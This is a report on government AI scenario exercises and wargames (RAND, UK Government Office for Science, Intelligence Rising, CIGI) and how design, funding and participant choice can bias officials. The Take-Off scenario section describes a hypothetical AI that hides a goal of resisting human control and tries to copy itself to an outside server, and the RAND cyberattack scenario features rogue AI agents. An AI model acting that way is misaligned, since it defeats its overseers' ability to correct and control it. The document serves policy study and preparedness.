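# Government scenario exercises on advanced AI: how they are run, how they influence officials, and how to keep them neutral

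## What government AI exercises are, and why their influence matters

Government scenario exercises on advanced AI use written scenarios, discussions and games to help officials prepare for AI much more capable than today's. Government offices write some of these exercises, and research institutes design and run others, with civil servants, political appointees and military officers among the players. The exercises are a form of foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to improve present decisions rather than to predict what will happen.

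Organisers want officials to learn something new from these exercises, but a session vivid enough to teach them can also persuade them of a particular view. Those officials may one day decide how fast their country builds AI and how its armed forces use it.

### Three forms of exercise

Every form of exercise starts from a scenario, a course of events that readers or players agree to treat as possible. In a written scenario set, officials read several contrasting futures and check a policy against each. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, ranging from slow progress to very rapid acceleration. Departments had already used an earlier set to stress-test their policies.

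A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people in assigned roles discuss and decide how to respond to a scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such sessions at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. Participants played the President's senior national security advisers. They faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and then learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The organisers wrote this second part of the scenario beforehand, so nothing the players decided in the first part could prevent it.

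In a wargame, players' decisions change what happens next, and there are usually opposing sides. In Intelligence Rising, for example, teams play the United States, China and AI developers in a race to build more powerful systems, and one team's moves can create problems for another.

Organisers use these names loosely. RAND calls the same two-hour sessions both "exercises" and "games", and people who call for "wargaming" often mean a guided discussion. When judging an exercise, it is more useful to ask who controls what happens next than what the exercise is called. In a tabletop exercise, the scenario's author does, so a slant is most likely to enter through the script. In a wargame, much depends on whoever decides the results of the players' moves.

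### AGI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, though definitions differ. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* uses the term for cognition at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. Smith and colleagues note that other definitions depend on how quickly such a system could go on to surpass people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records other definitions from speakers at a September 2025 roundtable in the US Capitol. One speaker meant general mental labour that a buyer can scale up at will, like millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another defined AGI by its strategic effect, as a machine for deception that leaves governments and militaries permanently uncertain. A third meant a system that substantially speeds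 up AI research itself.

The choice of how to define AGI affects what players recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and a US company then says that it has reached AGI and asks Washington for help. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. An organiser who puts one definition in the briefing therefore influences the advice players give.

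Takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, often because AI speeds up AI research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *Advanced AI possible futures* that researchers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI agents take over more of that work, each improvement shortens the wait for the next one.

In the UK scenarios, takeoff means that AI progress accelerates beyond current trends, while the middle course is that those trends continue. Current progress is already fast. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete on their own about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they were tasks that take about 12 hours. In the takeoff scenario, as the news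 outlet Global Government Forum summarises it in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years, the United States controls the leading systems with China close behind, and the resulting arms race makes safety a lower priority. Readers encounter this as a single story, but it combines a technical claim (AI improves very fast) with a political one (states race), and either could be true without the other.

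### Why rehearse at all

In making RAND's case for rehearsal, Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's potential effects are so large, and their form so uncertain, that the US government probably cannot deal with them mainly by legislating and planning ahead. Policy is more likely to develop in response to crises and specific incidents. Officials can still prepare for a crisis whose details they cannot foresee. RAND uses its sessions to find out which judgments officials would struggle to make, which capabilities they would need but lack, and which response plans (RAND calls them playbooks) nobody has written.

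The RAND team used a game rather than a written analysis because, in its view, games suit problems in which researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they connect. Players' choices and disagreements bring out those connections. In the cyberattack scenario, players concluded that the right responses to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI were incompatible. A Chinese attack called for rapid mobilisation to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan, while a rogue AI called for quick cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players therefore wanted the government to invest in working out who is behind an AI-enabled attack.

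The example also shows a limit of the method. The organisers had withheld the attacker's identity in the first half and listed attribution among the discussion questions, so the players' request for better attribution was unsurprising and should not count as an independent discovery. The session was still useful because it showed why attribution matters so much.

The argument also depends on the word "mainly". Participants in the Capitol roundtable drew a somewhat different lesson from the same uncertainty. They thought it strengthened the case for acting early, through measures that would be useful however AI develops. The Federation of American Scientists lists more government wargaming among its options, alongside independent testing of AI models and better information-sharing with developers. The UK is pursuing both preparation and legislation. In *Britain steps up national defences against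 growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are built for. It also said the government would explore strengthening a cyber security bill. So one can accept the case for rehearsal without accepting that law must wait for a disaster.

If RAND is right about crises, though, the influence of exercises matters more. Officials who must decide within hours or days have no time to study the problem, so they will rely on their existing understanding of it. If the event is unprecedented, that understanding may well come from an exercise they once attended.

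AI companies, which have a stake in the outcome, also appear to expect the ideas in circulation before a crisis to matter during it. The evidence comes from the companies' own planning rather than from government exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe. Much of the planning concerned educating members of Congress, and the executives hoped to shape the laws that US leaders would turn to after a first disaster. OpenAI replied that it runs preparedness exercises and does not treat their scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

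### How many exercises, and with which governments

Girven, who works on RAND's programme, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions in the past year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per session. The programme has since grown, and RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants on a pandemic that begins when an AI-generated virus escapes. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society.

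Some players in these exercises are not officials. Of the 50 players in the four cyberattack sessions, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one session had a government background, but only one of the 12 in another did. A large number of runs is therefore weak evidence that an exercise has reached many serving officials. The officials RAND invited came from the Departments of War (the Department of Defense in statute), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials who took part were civil servants, but several were military officials.

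Other governments have taken part in these exercises since 2025. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The exercise became the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

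The European sessions used the same "Day After" format as the American ones, so one institute's method, along with any slant it has, has reached officials of at least four governments.

### The worry about excitement

In autumn 2024, before most of this activity took place, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* called for exercises with decision-makers in government and industry. It was a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write. The post predicted capable AI agents within two years and warned that people working on AI safety could once again be unprepared. Its model was a set of five nonpartisan tabletop exercises that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, had run earlier that year with 175 participants to see how democratic institutions would hold up under an authoritarian president.

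A commenter replied that at least two groups already ran tabletop exercises on AI takeoff with decision-makers. The next person to reply wondered whether many national governments should hold such exercises, but would not want to take one to the military "only to have them become excited by capabilities".

That remark is half a sentence in a comment thread, with no evidence behind it, but the mechanism it points to is plausible. A scenario that shows what a hostile AI could do to a country's power grid also describes a weapon, and an officer whose job is to keep ahead of rivals has good reason to notice. A finance official could also leave a session on Chinese AI progress convinced that the state should subsidise data centres. Both would be examples of enthusiasm for capabilities, meaning greater support, after an exercise, for building or deploying more powerful AI sooner, including for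 military use.

It is too late to keep the military out of these exercises, since military officials were already taking part in RAND's sessions in 2025. Keeping them out was never obviously safe either, because officers who attend no exercise will still hear about advanced AI from contractors, the press and rivals' announcements, none of which are required to be balanced. Exercises might also make participants more cautious, since a group that has spent an hour failing to contain rogue agents could come away wanting AI development to slow down.

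An official who comes to favour faster AI development after an exercise may be right. If a rival really were about to gain a lasting advantage, the official would have learned something true. An exercise is at fault when its design pushes players towards a conclusion that the evidence does not support, whether that conclusion favours faster development or more caution.

### Knowledge, expectations and preferences

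An exercise can influence officials by changing what they know, what they think is likely, or what they want done. One of these can change without the others. An official may, for example, learn a great deal from a session and still want the same things done.

Changes in what officials know are the easiest to defend, because someone can check afterwards whether what they learned is true. The senior officials in the three European sessions spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for declaring one. They also found that they had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Both findings are true of their governments whether or not the fictional attack ever happens.

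Expectations are a harder case, because a scenario is an assumption, not evidence that the events in it will happen. The Government Office for Science presents its futures as tools, not predictions, and does not estimate how likely each one is. Girven likewise says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Players may still come to see a scenario as more likely after acting it out. Those in the Two Moonshots sessions had to accept for two hours that China had committed $200 billion to reaching AGI within a year, and could easily have left thinking such a programme more probable than before, despite seeing no new reason to think so. A programme made up only of crises adds to this risk. The UK set at least includes a future in which AI progress slows and disruption is smaller than expected, but someone who attends a single crisis session never sees it.

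In the same sessions, Predd and colleagues found that players who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI argued for a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedure. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up US progress or hold back China's. Those who put safety risks first were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

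Players with the same script gave opposite advice, which is mildly reassuring because the scenario did not dictate the answer. It also suggests that advice can depend on one contested belief, whether the first country to reach AGI keeps its lead, and that a briefing which quietly takes a side on that question could sway many players at once. We cannot tell from the sessions whether anyone changed their mind, since players may have arrived with the views they voiced.

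The remark about the military concerns preferences, but an exercise could produce the excitement through any of the three. An officer may discover a use for AI they had not considered, come to believe that a rival is closer to AGI than the evidence suggests, or find that every option offered involves building more. Organisers would need a different remedy in each case. Presenting the evidence more carefully could correct the false belief about the rival, but would not fix a lopsided list of options.

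## Setting the purpose, the sponsor's role and the guest list

Before anyone writes a scenario, the organiser has to decide what the exercise is for, how much say the sponsor (the body that commissions or pays for it) will have, and whom to invite. These decisions limit what anyone can conclude from the session, however well it runs.

### What the exercise is for

In a 2020 dissertation, Elizabeth Bartels, who designs and studies games at RAND, described four types of game that can inform policy. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, summarise them:

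- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may develop.
- Alternative conditions games vary the players' circumstances to learn how those circumstances affect decisions.
- Innovation games look for new options that break with current policy.
- Evaluation games judge what players do against a standard.

RAND's crisis sessions are mostly system exploration, since the team wants to learn which judgments and capabilities matter. The same cyberattack script could become an alternative conditions game if organisers told half the groups that China was responsible and the other half that a rogue AI was, then compared their advice. It could become an evaluation if a ministry wrote down beforehand what a good response would include and checked whether its officials managed it. A comparison requires similar groups and a fixed script. Smith and colleagues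 made small changes to their script between sessions to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable when exploring but would undermine a comparison.

In all four types, organisers collect data for someone to use afterwards, whereas a teaching game is run for its players. Bartels considers the benefits of games for military education well documented, and also wrote in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), an article advising sponsors, that players learn the most from a game and that a written report cannot reproduce the experience.

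The same article warns sponsors against using a game to prove anything. Players make decisions in an artificial setting, and nobody has real-world data on technology that does not yet exist. Games help most while the nature of a problem is still unclear. Once officials are fairly sure of their approach, new ideas come too late to change it. Games are also the wrong method for questions that need a numerical answer, so a minister cannot use an AI exercise to find out how likely a takeoff is.

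Teaching and persuasion can feel the same to players. An organiser who wants to teach, unlike one who wants to persuade, can be satisfied when players understand an argument and still reject it. Before funding an exercise, a sponsor can check which aim the organiser has by asking them to describe a successful session that left officials' policy views unchanged.

Intelligence Rising, the game about an AI race, is a hard case for neutrality. Its designers want both to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI, and they call it primarily a teaching game. Raising awareness of an agreed risk, such as flooding, is ordinary teaching. But experts disagree about the size of AI's catastrophic risks, so making players feel those risks keenly means taking a side.

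The two aims also conflict. The facilitators, who lead the sessions, noticed that players usually began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and moved on to catastrophic risks as play continued. That shift is a success for raising awareness, but it has little value as exploration because the designers had built a game in which teams develop ever more powerful AI. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the Gruetzemacher et al. paper, in which they acknowledge "pushing narratives in particular directions".

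Intelligence Rising's facilitators nevertheless draw policy advice from their experience, including that governments should assess early whether they might need to nationalise AI development. The advice may be right, but it needs evidence from outside the game. Other lessons look more like the result of real exploration. For example, the facilitators grew more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected Western states' autonomy, and the aim of raising awareness did not require that conclusion. A sponsor could reasonably hire Intelligence Rising to teach officials, as long as nobody then cites the players' growing alarm as evidence that the danger is large.

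### How sponsors and senior people interfere

Even after agreeing a purpose with the sponsor, a director has to defend it against their own superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor, according to *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014). Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College with more than thirty years' experience of wargaming, had seen all three try to change a game's design, sometimes during play.

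He objects partly because leaders who once designed games lose the skill while they run organisations, and because past success makes them overconfident about things they do not control.

His other objection is that they have a conflict of interest. He draws on David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud, which found three risk factors in nearly every case: the perpetrators thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected an experiment to give exactly the same result twice. All three can apply to people with a stake in a national-security game. A sponsor who has championed a policy can nudge the game towards it, and nobody can rerun the game to check, so the interference casts doubt on the results even if the sponsor's suggestion was good.

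AI exercises fit this pattern uncomfortably well, because many people who would commission one already have firm views on how soon AGI will arrive. These risk factors are a reason to take precautions, but they do not prove that anyone has cheated.

Downes-Martin's evidence is his own experience. In one major game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overruled the director and changed the design partway through. The sponsor lost critical information, and analysts could not connect what happened before the change with what happened after it. In another, a retired three-star officer redesigned the game while playing it and damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it. We can't judge from these cases how common the problem is, but they show that interference can harm sponsors as well as come from them.

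Most of Downes-Martin's remedies come before play begins. The director should interview the sponsor in person for about an hour, with the sponsor's staff in the room, and ask what the sponsor wants, why, what has prevented the sponsor from getting it, and when the sponsor will move to another post. Asking why narrows a broad topic to what the sponsor needs and shows whom the sponsor hopes to influence with the results. Asking about obstacles brings out hidden agendas and failed attempts. The date of the next posting sets the deadline, because a game has little effect if its sponsor leaves before using the results. The director then writes up the answers in one to three pages for the sponsor to sign or correct. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012), an earlier version of the argument, notes that the director may at this point advise the sponsor to use something other than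 a game.

He wants the director to meet prospective senior players while the design can still change, adopt any good ideas they have, ask them to commit to playing the game as designed, and find someone else if they refuse. Funding should come from outside the sponsor's control, and the director's career should not depend on the outcome. If superiors still order a change during play, the director should carry it out and record in the report who asked for it and how it probably affected the results, though this record offers little protection if the sponsor can edit the report.

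Bartels is more open to sponsors' involvement. In the War on the Rocks article, Bartels writes that designers work as closely with the sponsor as they can, and that some changes during play are normal because a rigid design can bore the players and produce poor data. But designers must explain such changes. Wargamers still cite Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, as a warning because its organisers changed the rules without clear justification and players lost faith in it.

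The two views are compatible if the sponsor chooses the question and the designer decides how to pursue it. For example, a sponsor may properly ask what the government should do if a rival comes close to AGI, but is interfering if it insists that the scenario put the rival twelve months from success, because players' advice depends heavily on how much time they think they have.

### Games rigged for careers and budgets

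Some interference is deliberate. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a working group of experienced wargamers who met in October 2017 and split into two teams. One team listed what makes a game valuable to the US Department of Defense and what gets in the way. The other worked out how to build a game that would deceive the officials relying on it.

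Many of the second team's methods would be hard to spot from outside. An organiser can set objectives so general that they hide the intended result, or limit the game's scope to exclude rival options. They can also fill teams with people whose biases are known, let the sponsor lead the home side (called Blue in wargames), or appoint an idea's advocates to judge whether it works. Afterwards, they can leave inconvenient episodes out of the report.

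Careers and budgets give people a motive to skew games. The first team wrote that even well-meant games can be spoiled when someone chooses a scenario to support a military service's traditional purchases, or when military organisations are reluctant to play games that Blue, their own side, might lose. Bartels adds that many designers are contractors who want to please current and future clients, while others work in offices that may press them to support a "party line".

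A list of methods for rigging games does not show how often people use them. It is still useful for AI exercises, especially because Downes-Martin and colleagues do not assume bad faith. At best, they write, deception comes from people who believe they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them. In AI exercises, that kind of conviction is probably a greater danger than bad faith. A sponsor convinced that catastrophe is close, or that China is about to win, may see a one-sided scenario as realistic.

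The group proposed 29 safeguards, including an independent review board with the power to reject a game's assumptions, and outside monitors during play. It also wanted sponsors and other interested parties to play the opposing side (Red), and never to play Blue or act as judges. It expected complaints about cost, and said sponsors should weigh the cost against the game's importance. A review board would probably be too much for a two-hour tabletop exercise, but the organisers could show the script and the list of options to one knowledgeable person who disagrees with them.

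The group also advises organisers to keep the game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, to help the sponsor accept the results, but not to let those preconceptions drive the design. This advice is harder to follow. In an AI exercise, the sponsor's main preconception may well be about how fast AI will improve, and every scenario has to assume something about that.

### Who pays for the AI exercises

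Smith and colleagues report that RAND paid for its cyberattack sessions with operating income and gifts, including gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. RAND links to a full list of funders on the web page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which runs the sessions, and states there that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

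By Downes-Martin's standard this is a good arrangement, because no government office with a stake in the result controls the money. But donors can still influence which crises officials rehearse, even without changing any findings. Several of the named donors are prominent funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says it initiated the research itself, but gifts help determine which research an institute can afford to repeat hundreds of times.

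Intelligence Rising's first research funding came from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, and later funding came from an individual donor, Ramana Kumar. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse. Four of the games were for AI companies, which are among the actors the game portrays, and two of those companies paid. Facilitators received a fixed rate for paid games, so their pay did not depend on the result, but like other contractors they had a reason to keep clients happy. Since 2024 the game has belonged to a UK charity that its team set up partly to raise awareness of AI risks.

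Government bodies have been partners in other exercises, including the Privy Council Office in CIGI's Ottawa workshop and the UK AI Security Institute in the European sessions. In Ottawa, staff of Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups. A government partner makes it more likely that someone will use the results, but also gives the sponsor more opportunities to shape them.

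The CIGI initiative that ran the workshop exists to reduce global risks from AI, and it chose scenarios that would bring out neglected security risks. It reports that participants recommended, among other things, preventing AGI anywhere until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Participants may well have reached that view independently, but because the host already leaned that way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the host had been sceptical.

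### Who took part

The exercises drew on very different groups of people.

| Exercise | Size | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| RAND cyberattack sessions (Smith and colleagues) | 4 sessions, 50 people | 17 current or former US officials, 33 analysts |
| RAND pandemic sessions (Shenk and colleagues) | 10 sessions, 119 people | Senior officials, analysts and subject experts |
| European cyber sessions (Shamir and colleagues) | 3 sessions, 15 to 20 people each | Senior government officials |
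| Ottawa workshop (CIGI) | 1 day, about 30 people | Security and intelligence officials, AI researchers, industry representatives |
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 43 games, usually 8 to 12 people, but 20 to 60 at conferences | Mainly students, trainees, academics, and staff of think tanks, NGOs and companies |

Of the 17 officials in RAND's cyberattack sessions, seven were "principals", RAND's term for the most senior, and ten were staff. Smith and colleagues are not quite consistent about which groups included principals. Their text describes two groups that included principals and two mixed groups that also contained former principals, while their table lists principals in three groups and none in the fourth. The table also combines serving and former officials, which matters more because the number of players who could act on what they had learned may be well below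 17.

The 43 Intelligence Rising games were further from government. Five were played at conferences, and the rest were for university courses (7), think tanks or NGOs (7), student groups (6), non-academic training courses (6), AI companies (4), academic groups (3), insurance companies (2) and "other" groups (3). No government group is listed, although officials may have played as individuals or in the "other" groups. So when the facilitators report that governments in the game made policy slowly and reactively, they are mostly describing how people outside government imagine officials behave.

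These players had also largely selected themselves. Groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games were held at events of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that at least one team championed AI safety in almost every game. They acknowledge that the players' own biases may explain this, so a game played by, for example, procurement officers might have had no such team.

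RAND chose its guests more deliberately. The team began with offices that deal with AI policy and added agencies whose work AGI might affect. It then invited people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's own AI experts, along with policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Those later steps favour people who already think the subject is important.

Self-selection matters because players' advice tends to follow their beliefs, as it did in the Two Moonshots sessions that Predd and colleagues ran. If an organiser invites eight people who mainly fear falling behind China and four who mainly fear unsafe AI, most of the group will probably favour speed. Reversing the numbers would probably produce a majority for restraint, even with the same script. Neither result would be much evidence of what officials in general want.

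How much self-selection harms an exercise depends on the exercise's purpose. For system exploration, a self-selected group can still supply a good list of considerations, and RAND wanted a wide range of players for that reason. The need to know who was behind the attack, for example, came up in every cyberattack session. The script may have helped prompt it, but the groups differed so much that it is unlikely to be the result of one guest list. The number of players who favoured an option is much less informative.

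Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting people for the office they hold, including officials in energy, health or finance who have shown no interest in AI but would take part in decisions during a crisis. They can also report who attended each session, separating serving officials from former ones. Downes-Martin and colleagues propose that someone other than the sponsor choose the players, that the director be able to move people between teams to correct an imbalance, and that the analysis account for players' known leanings.

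### Whether to invite military officers

Military officers would help to manage many of the crises that these exercises portray. If none attend, analysts must guess what the armed forces could do and how quickly, and players may recommend steps that no commander could carry out. Excluding officers would also bias the exercise, since Downes-Martin and colleagues list excluding real experts as one way to rig a game.

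Inviting officers carries two risks. Some have careers and budgets that depend on new weapons, and the wargaming literature gives good reason to worry about that. A senior officer may also dominate a discussion among civilians of lower rank. But in the same literature, sponsors and judges with a stake in the result are at least as great a concern as players. One officer among twelve participants has far less influence than a military AI programme office that pays for the exercise, picks the players and leads the Blue team.

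Organisers should generally invite officers to crisis exercises, but military offices that want to buy AI should not sponsor or judge them. Planners, lawyers and operational commanders are better choices as players than staff from AI programmes, who can brief the players on what a system does without joining a team. The case for inviting officers is weaker when a session is meant only to teach civilian officials about AI, because officers' expertise adds less there.

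## Writing a set of alternative AI futures

Writing several futures with different assumptions about AI progress can keep a sponsor's view of that progress from driving an exercise. The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* is a useful example because the Government Office for Science published its method, scores and instructions to departments alongside the scenarios. The writers aimed for balance but fell short in places, and others writing scenarios can learn from those shortcomings.

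### From evidence to five scenarios

The method begins with critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the future of AI but that nobody can yet settle. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) describes how the first UK set of scenarios was made in 2023. With advice from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five clusters. It gave each cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, such as tightly controlled or open access to the best models, which made 32 combinations. The team then used a technique called morphological analysis, checking the outcomes against one another and removing incoherent or implausible combinations. Experts voted to narrow the remaining 13 to five.

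For 2026, the office kept this framework but rewrote the evidence supporting it. Thirteen government bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops, and the outside advisers came from universities, think tanks, Google DeepMind and IBM. The office also made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because AI can be widely used without causing many job losses. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5.

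| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
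| Adoption | Use is regular but patchy, with tight limits on autonomy | AI runs through the whole economy with wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over military AI drives conflict | Rivalry and militarisation persist, but states agree on standards |

The two ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, and a security score of 5 still includes some malicious use. Each scenario consists of six scores and a narrative that explains how the scores could occur together.

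| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data slow AI progress after 2028, and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) nearly catch up with the leading models, which helps both small firms and criminals. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but firms use it to replace staff, two US companies take nearly the whole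 market, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

Pairing the scenarios like this is good design because officials who compare the two slow futures, or the two middle ones, can see that economics and politics matter as well as the technology. Take-Off isn't paired with another scenario, which causes problems later.

The method narrows the options, but people still have to choose the scenarios, because six scales with five values each allow 15,625 combinations. Four of the 2026 scenarios are based on those the experts chose in 2023. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture, and does not mention a second vote.

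The writers also left out new UK government policies so that departments could test their own. That rule is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the UK and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have agreed on international safety standards with the EU and other allies. A department can't use that scenario to test whether the UK should push for such standards, because they already exist in it.

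### Take-Off, one uncertainty at a time

Take-Off is the scenario most likely to end up in a crisis exercise, and it has something to say about all six uncertainties.

- Capability (5): AI takes over AI research, which sets off the takeoff. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time.
- Distribution and model access (2): The leading US companies merge into a partnership with the government, which gets the best systems first. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access some months later and the public some months after that. China nationalises its AI sector.
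- Security (1): During training, the leading system acquires a goal of resisting human control, and nobody notices. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work.
- Adoption (4): Military and commercial pressure puts AI into critical systems quickly. Economic growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom, though the gains go increasingly to people who own assets.
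- Labour displacement (5): Unemployment rises above recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Managers approve AI recommendations they barely understand.
- Global cooperation (1): The arms race is as tense as the Cold War. States take reckless risks to avoid falling permanently behind, and the UK loses much of its influence.

This outcome requires fast progress and a race between states, but people also have to dismiss the warnings and hand over critical systems before anyone discovers the AI's goals. Officials can use the scenario without believing every step, and it is often more productive for them to ask which step their own department could prevent.

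### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Most of the 2023 scenarios have a recognisable successor.

| 2023 | 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Firms find more uses for existing AI, even without breakthroughs |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more on the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, since mass job losses require it |
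| Unpredictable Advanced AI, and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | The two merge, with loss of control as the main theme |
| (none) | Augmented Growth | New |

Adding Augmented Growth reversed the team's deliberate choice in 2023 to exclude any largely favourable future. The team made that choice because its scenarios left out new UK policy, and most of the experts it consulted thought that AI would not turn out well without policy. That reasoning is coherent, but all five resulting scenarios described problems for government to solve, so almost any reader would conclude that government should step in. One of the office's headline findings in 2026, that AI could do serious harm "without government intervention", partly reflects the same design. The scenarios are better evidence about which interventions might help than about whether to intervene.

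The office wrote the first set quickly but was slow to publish it in full. Summaries of the five scenarios appeared in October 2023 in the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which promised a full report "shortly". Both documents are annexes to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from DSIT, the UK's technology department. The full report is dated January 2024, but according to the discussion paper's update log, it came out on 28 April 2025, eighteen months after the summaries. The log contains no explanation for the delay. Policymakers could already read the short narratives, so the delay mainly kept outsiders from examining the method and the scores.

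The writers had warned that parts of the report might soon become outdated, and some did. At the low end of the 2023 capability scale, AI in 2030 would still respond only when prompted, under human supervision. By June 2026, the office was describing systems that already worked through long tasks with little human help, so AI had passed the low end of the scale four years early. Most experts in 2023 also doubted that open models would catch up with those of the leading laboratories. Evidence from 2026 suggests they are about three months behind.

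The uncertainties lasted much better than the stories. When the office reviewed its original five uncertainties, it decided that they still covered the main questions and changed only some names and boundaries. The owner of a set of scenarios should therefore maintain the uncertainties and the stories separately. The uncertainties may need a review every two or three years, but the stories' starting facts can go stale in months, so somebody should check them before every session. In Slow Burn, for example, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030. An organiser should check that claim against what current systems can do before asking officials to take it seriously.

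### How departments use the set

The office recommends three kinds of exercise:

- In stress-testing, a team takes an existing policy through all five futures, notes where it fails, and looks for actions that help in several of them.
- In backcasting, the team picks the future it wants and works backwards from 2030 to the steps that would lead there.
- In a shock exercise, the team asks what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. One of the office's examples is a pleasant surprise, in which the whole world supports the same industry safety standards.

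Stress-testing is the safest of these for neutrality, since nobody has to say which future they prefer. Backcasting is riskier with this set because most teams would choose Augmented Growth without much thought, as it combines an economic boom with the highest scores for security and cooperation. As a useful check, the office suggests asking how policymakers, citizens or service providers in another part of the world would read the scenarios and whether they would prefer a different one.

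The office describes in detail how one department, the Department of Health and Social Care, used the scenarios. The department kept the framework but took highly capable AI as a given, because it thought the real question was how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from AI. It therefore used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It worked out what each would mean for patients, staff and social care, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check whether the results were credible. The case study doesn't name any policy that changed as a result of this work.

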